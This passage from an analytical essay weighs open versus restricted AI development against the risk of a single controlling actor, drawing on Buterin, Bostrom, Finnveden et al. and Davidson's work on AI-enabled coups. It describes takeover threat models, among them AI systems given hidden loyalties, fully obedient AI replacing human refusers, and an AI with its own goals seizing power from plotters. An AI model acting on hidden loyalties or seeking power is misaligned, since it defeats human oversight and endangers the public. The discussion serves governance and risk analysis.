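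The draft closely follows the distinction between use and control. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through interfaces, which AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls don't cover. Companies already have to register before licensing weights abroad if the technology is on the list, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains, and may later need an export licence. The ministry has also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, so the draft would not necessarily end them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the message as being that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply but could.

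The strongest models have meanwhile become harder to get. Anthropic has limited Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computers, to selected organisations that use it for defence. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' hacking abilities. Developers have reason to restrict their models, because criminals can download a model as easily as anyone else, but the restrictions also keep the technology from developers trying to catch up.

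*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing each model's openness on an assessment of its risks, so that developers release safer models fully and dangerous ones only in part. If the most capable models are also the riskiest, this would restrict access to the technology that the leader's advantage depends on and open the rest. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that the decision has to come before publication, because nobody can recall weights afterwards.

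The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, laboratories that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The exemption would also make it easier for the leading laboratories to cooperate in other ways, so the releases would have to be useful enough to justify it. In early 2026, open models were only six or seven months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's index. To give followers anything better than they can already download, American laboratories would have to publish models equal to their best after a shorter delay than that.

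## Whether one controller would last, and whether many would be safer

Forced licences, taxes on closed products and early releases of powerful models all have drawbacks. They are justified only if a leader that outgrew everyone else would take control (premise 6), and if the result would be worse than a world with many powerful actors. Buterin discusses the first condition only briefly and assumes the second.

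### From the largest share to lasting control

Premise 6 combines several steps, and a leader can stop at any of them. The actor with the most resources can't always dominate. On Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth, yet Britain won the Opium War of 1839–42 and took Hong Kong. An actor that could dominate may also choose not to, as Italy has chosen not to dominate San Marino. And conquest may not last. Qin conquered all its rivals, but rebels brought down its dynasty about fifteen years later.

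The lead ratio in the growth models measures only the share of resources. Suppose a leader with nearly all the resources has a 50 per cent chance of being able to dominate the rest, the same chance of then doing so, and the same chance of then making its control last. Its overall chance of lasting control is one in eight. If advanced AI raised each chance to 80 per cent, the overall chance would be about half. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the chance of lasting control depends on whether AI makes the steps after gaining resources easier.

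### What would count as a single controller

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton's top agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations can do neither. Even a world government would fall short if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

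Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed. Even without a government, he would count all advanced societies as one agency if they came to hold the same basic values. He would also count a moral code whose followers favoured one another, if it had so many followers that people were better off joining and was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. Copyleft uses the same incentive to join in a much smaller field.

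All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a wasteful rush to colonise space. Their main drawback is that when one goes bad, nothing outside it can help. Today a badly governed country may fall behind its neighbours or face intervention from them. Its people can emigrate, or see that others live better and demand the same, and foreign technology eventually reaches it. A bad singleton would face none of these outside influences. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

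He thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands to city-states to nations. That is weak evidence, because the number of independent countries has more than doubled since 1945.

Buterin's conclusion is therefore too broad if it condemns every singleton. A world republic whose citizens could replace its government would be very different from a company that had outgrown everyone else. But his argument concerns the second kind, where the winner of an economic race never needed anyone's agreement. Bostrom notes that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly than one a technological leader made for itself.

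### When nobody has to obey

Every ruler so far has needed other people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025, full report) points out that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. It argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence and let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to obey, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, nobody stops the coup in about one of every 23,000 attempts. If AI that never refuses does the work of 990 of them, none of the other ten stops it about 90 per cent of the time.

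Davidson and colleagues describe three things that would make such a coup easier. AI workers might be personally loyal to the head of an institution. Someone might give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies would be at risk too. *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes: taking over the existing armed forces, building a private force of AI-controlled weapons, and using elected office to dismantle the checks on it.

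Such a coup could happen even if the first five premises of Buterin's argument were false. A small group could seize either of two countries with equal resources and equal growth rates. The spread of technology between the countries would keep the group from ruling the world, but it wouldn't protect the people of the country it had seized. If the group seized the leading country, it could also stop that country's firms from selling technology abroad, which Davidson thinks a leader would have to do to outgrow the rest.

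The plotters might not stay in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to monitor it. An AI system with its own goals would then have an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself.

Outsiders might have little warning. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that everyone can see a new data centre, but a company could improve its algorithms very quickly without anyone else knowing. It might also keep its best systems for its own research, leaving a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of them. Davidson puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, at around 50 per cent within five years, though this is one researcher's judgement. Nobody has yet staged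 a coup of this kind, but the danger requires only that AI be capable and obedient, and developers are working hard to make it both.

### How control could become permanent

A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below one in a million. No human institution has come close, because rulers die, their successors want different things, and eventually subjects rebel or foreigners invade.

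"AGI and Lock-in" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could solve these problems. Lock-in here means a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse. *What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's earlier definition, in which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they don't change over time.

The first requirement is to preserve the regime's goals. The meaning of a written constitution changes as new generations of judges interpret it. Finnveden et al. suggest storing AI systems that understand in detail what the founders wanted, and consulting those systems whenever a new question comes up, even after the founders have died.

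Digital storage makes mistakes, but copies can correct one another. Take a file of a trillion bits, about 125 gigabytes, and suppose every bit in every copy has a one in a million chance of flipping each day. Once a day a computer compares the copies and restores whatever the majority shows. With three copies, about three wrong bits a day still get through. With five copies, one gets through every 270 years or so, and with nine copies, one every 20 trillion years. (The figures are illustrative, and they assume that errors in different copies are independent.)

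The regime must also pursue its goals faithfully. The goals of AI systems that learn from experience might gradually change, so the regime could restart the systems from the stored originals and have them check each other's decisions. These safeguards work only if somebody has learned to build AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Otherwise the regime might preserve a goal that no human chose.

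The last requirement is that the regime has no serious rivals. AI soldiers and police would make a revolt much harder, and a regime with most of the world's economic and military power would have no strong enemies abroad. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it well enough, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

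Some things could still disturb the regime. A natural disaster could destroy every copy unless the regime spread them widely. An alien civilisation could arrive. The regime could also decide to change its own goals, if its founders had allowed that. A more ordinary danger is an error that all the copies share, because comparing them with one another would not reveal it. Hackers could exploit the same weakness in all of them at once.

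The argument makes permanent control look possible, but it doesn't show that anyone would set it up well enough to last. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky counts lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this may be the most important century in history. He wrote that when only Riedel's informal notes were available, and the later paper fills some of the gap. Even a modest chance of permanence still matters, because a mistake that nobody can ever correct is much more serious than one that lasts a century.

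### Why many free actors could be fatal

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the strongest reason to hesitate before spreading power as widely as possible, even if a single controller could be a permanent disaster. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He considers it luck that a bomb instead requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

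If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, secrecy would not have worked for long. Governments could have closed every physics department, but banned researchers would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method for themselves. Sooner or later somebody would have used a bomb on a city, and others would have done the same.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if more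 than half of world output is lost for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has grounds to be confident it is false.

If one person in a million belongs to that destructive minority, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide. Persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of potential attackers lowers it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the possibilities span three orders of magnitude and about 5 per cent if they span six, which matches Bostrom's own rough estimate.

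The same reasoning applies to access. If ten million people can get a dangerous technology, cutting that number to five million would do little good, but cutting it to a few dozen might do a lot.

States could be dangerous even without fanatics. If a weapon let the side that struck first disarm the other, two governments that both preferred peace might still attack out of fear. In another of Bostrom's cases, many people each do something slightly profitable, and the combined harm is ruinous. The more independent actors there are, the harder it is for them to agree to stop.

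### A closer race leaves less time

Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if AI developers all publish their algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so the race gets closer. That could be dangerous if part of the safety work has to wait until the rest of the system is finished.

If safety work takes six months, a developer with a ten-month lead can do it and still finish first, but one with a four-month lead would fall behind a rival that skips it. Recent estimates put open-weight models about three to ten months behind closed ones, so a six-month delay could already change which of two ordinary competitors finishes first. A close race also puts a developer at a disadvantage if its safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

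The more developers compete, the more likely it is that at least one will be reckless. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of skipping the safety work, the chance that at least one skips it is 27 per cent with three developers and 88 per cent with twenty. Coordination would lower these figures, but it gets harder as the number of developers rises.

Having many AI systems might not protect anyone either. Developers who build on the same open code may all copy the same flaw, so their systems could fail together. Even a stable balance between powerful AI systems might be bad for people. Bostrom observes that competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

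Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Outsiders who can examine a system are more likely to notice dangers that its developers would rather not see, and a small group is less likely to capture the future. He treats the chance of a singleton as a separate matter. Openness reduces that chance too, but he thinks the world may need a singleton if some technology favours attack over defence. He tentatively concludes that, for someone who wants to prevent existential catastrophe, the political effects of a closer race are negative on balance.

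One part of his analysis supports Buterin. In completely closed research, each group must make every discovery itself, so its odds of winning rise faster than its size. When groups share their results and the winner adds only the final insight, its odds may rise roughly in proportion to size. If one laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a hundred others have ten each, the large one wins 99 per cent of the time when odds are proportional to the square of size, but only half the time when they are proportional to size. Openness therefore weakens premise 1 as well as premise 4. But in the proportional case a group of ten wins the other half of the time, and with enough spare computing power that group might capture the future by itself.

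### Whether the danger calls for one controller

Bostrom's vulnerable world would need policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction, and an institution that could settle disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation. Neither has to cover taxes, trade or most other things governments do. He emphasises that the policing only has to cover acts that almost everybody strongly condemns. So his argument supports a much narrower power than a singleton's.

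Some dangers require even less. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that biologists wouldn't need synthesis machines of their own. Biologists could then use the technology without controlling it, which is what Buterin objects to in closed products. In this case there is a good reason for the restriction, and no single actor has to control anything else.

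But narrow powers may be hard to enforce without broad ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but it has no army. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. An institution that could stop the United States or China as well as North Korea would need either the lasting consent of the two larger countries or more force than they have. Bostrom admits that, under his hypothesis, a single superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose safety in an emergency.

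The policing could be just as hard to contain. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to anything suspicious. At 140 dollars per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Because a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, governments would have to build the system in advance. Yet Bostrom's earlier paper includes surveillance among the technologies that could make a singleton permanent. He concedes that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

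The two dangers also build up differently. Suppose that creating a single controller carries a one-off 20 per cent risk of permanent disaster, while a world of many actors has a 0.22 per cent risk each year. After a century, the total risks are about equal. After a thousand years, the world of many actors has had a nearly 90 per cent chance of disaster. But if better defences halve its yearly risk every 50 years, its total risk never exceeds about 15 per cent. On these invented figures, the case for many actors depends on making their world steadily safer.

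The dangers also depend on how many actors have the leader's technology. Spreading it to five or ten large followers might be enough to prevent a single controller, but a lone fanatic can use it only if it reaches the public. Publishing a model's weights gives both groups access, because nobody can choose who downloads them. The main weakness in using the argument from scale to defend unrestricted openness is that the argument requires far fewer recipients than open publication reaches.

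### Building defences for everyone

Buterin's answer is to make attacks harder. In "My techno-optimism" (2023) he proposed building protective technology faster than dangerous technology and making the protections available to everyone, so that nobody has to rely on a central guardian. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His examples include cleaner indoor air, which would slow epidemics, and more secure software. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development also favours protective technologies over dangerous ones, but doesn't require the protective ones to be open.

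Some defences work well even when they are far from perfect. If each person infected with a new disease passes it to three others, measures that block 70 per cent of infections bring that number down to 0.9, and the epidemic dies out. But a defence that stops 70 per cent of nuclear missiles would still leave cities in ruins. Defensive acceleration therefore has better prospects against pandemics than against weapons that are catastrophic if even one gets through. Bostrom notes that some technologies may favour attack even when defence is as good as it can be, and against these, speeding up protective research would give only temporary protection.

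Everybody also has to install the defences. Publishing a design for a cheap air filter doesn't clean the air in a school that can't afford one. Attackers can study open defences too, but makers of encryption software have long accepted this risk because outside experts find many of the faults in their software.

Buterin accepts that defence may come too slowly. In "d/acc: One Year Later" (January 2025) he discussed a way to slow AI worldwide in an emergency. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them keep running only if three international bodies approved each week. By withholding approval, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Approval would apply to all the machines or none, so nobody could exempt particular ones. The bodies could stop AI but couldn't use this power to rule. However, the scheme would require every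 major chip-maker to cooperate, and a leader in AI with its own chip factories could refuse.

### Sharing with some, and sharing later

Several designs fall between one controller and openness to all, and don't require anyone to publish a model's weights. To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders, set and enforce rules against misuse, and check for secret loyalties. They also recommend that governments increase oversight of the projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If courts and legislatures had AI as good as the president's, they would be much better able to notice and resist an attempt to seize power.

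Rival developers could also own part of one another. Bostrom mentions cross-holdings of shares, joint research ventures and pledges to collaborate. If the winner of a race gets 100 and the loser nothing, a developer may skip safety work to win. If shareholdings give the winner 60 and the loser 40, winning is worth only 20 more than losing, so developers have less reason to skip safety work. Sharing the gains also slows the drift toward a single controlling actor, because the follower earns something from the leader's success. The arrangement works only if the leader honours it after winning.

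A single joint project would go further and end the race among its members. Rose Hadshar and Davidson considered such a project for Western countries in "Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" (2024) and worried mainly that it would concentrate power. If each member could veto dangerous uses, the project would be hard to turn against any of them, but it might also be slow to act in a crisis. The people running it would still have the kind of exclusive access that makes a coup possible.

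As another compromise, a developer could publish each system a year after completing it, which would give defenders time to prepare. But followers would stay at least a year behind unless they made discoveries of their own, and a fixed lag leaves them further behind when growth is faster. To prevent that gap from widening, the delay would have to shrink as growth sped up, which is when defenders would most need the time.

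A developer could instead be open at first and become closed once its systems are dangerous. Bostrom sees the appeal, since work published long before the final stage would have spread anyway, but he points out that a reversible policy doesn't guarantee sharing later. OpenAI publicly committed to openness when it began in 2015, but by 2023 it wouldn't disclose even the size of GPT-4.

The easiest exceptions to agree on concern the kind of information shared. Bostrom thinks that openness about safety methods is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and how it is governed. Sharing this information lets outsiders supervise the leading project without helping them build a rival system, so it does little to narrow the project's lead.

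Davidson told Gultasli that governments should prepare an agreement between the West and China now, which could include a coordinated pause, because negotiations take too long to begin in a crisis. He thinks China might accept because it is behind and would gain a larger say. The leading side also has to agree, and the best-known precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections before the Americans disarmed. It refused and went on building its own bomb.
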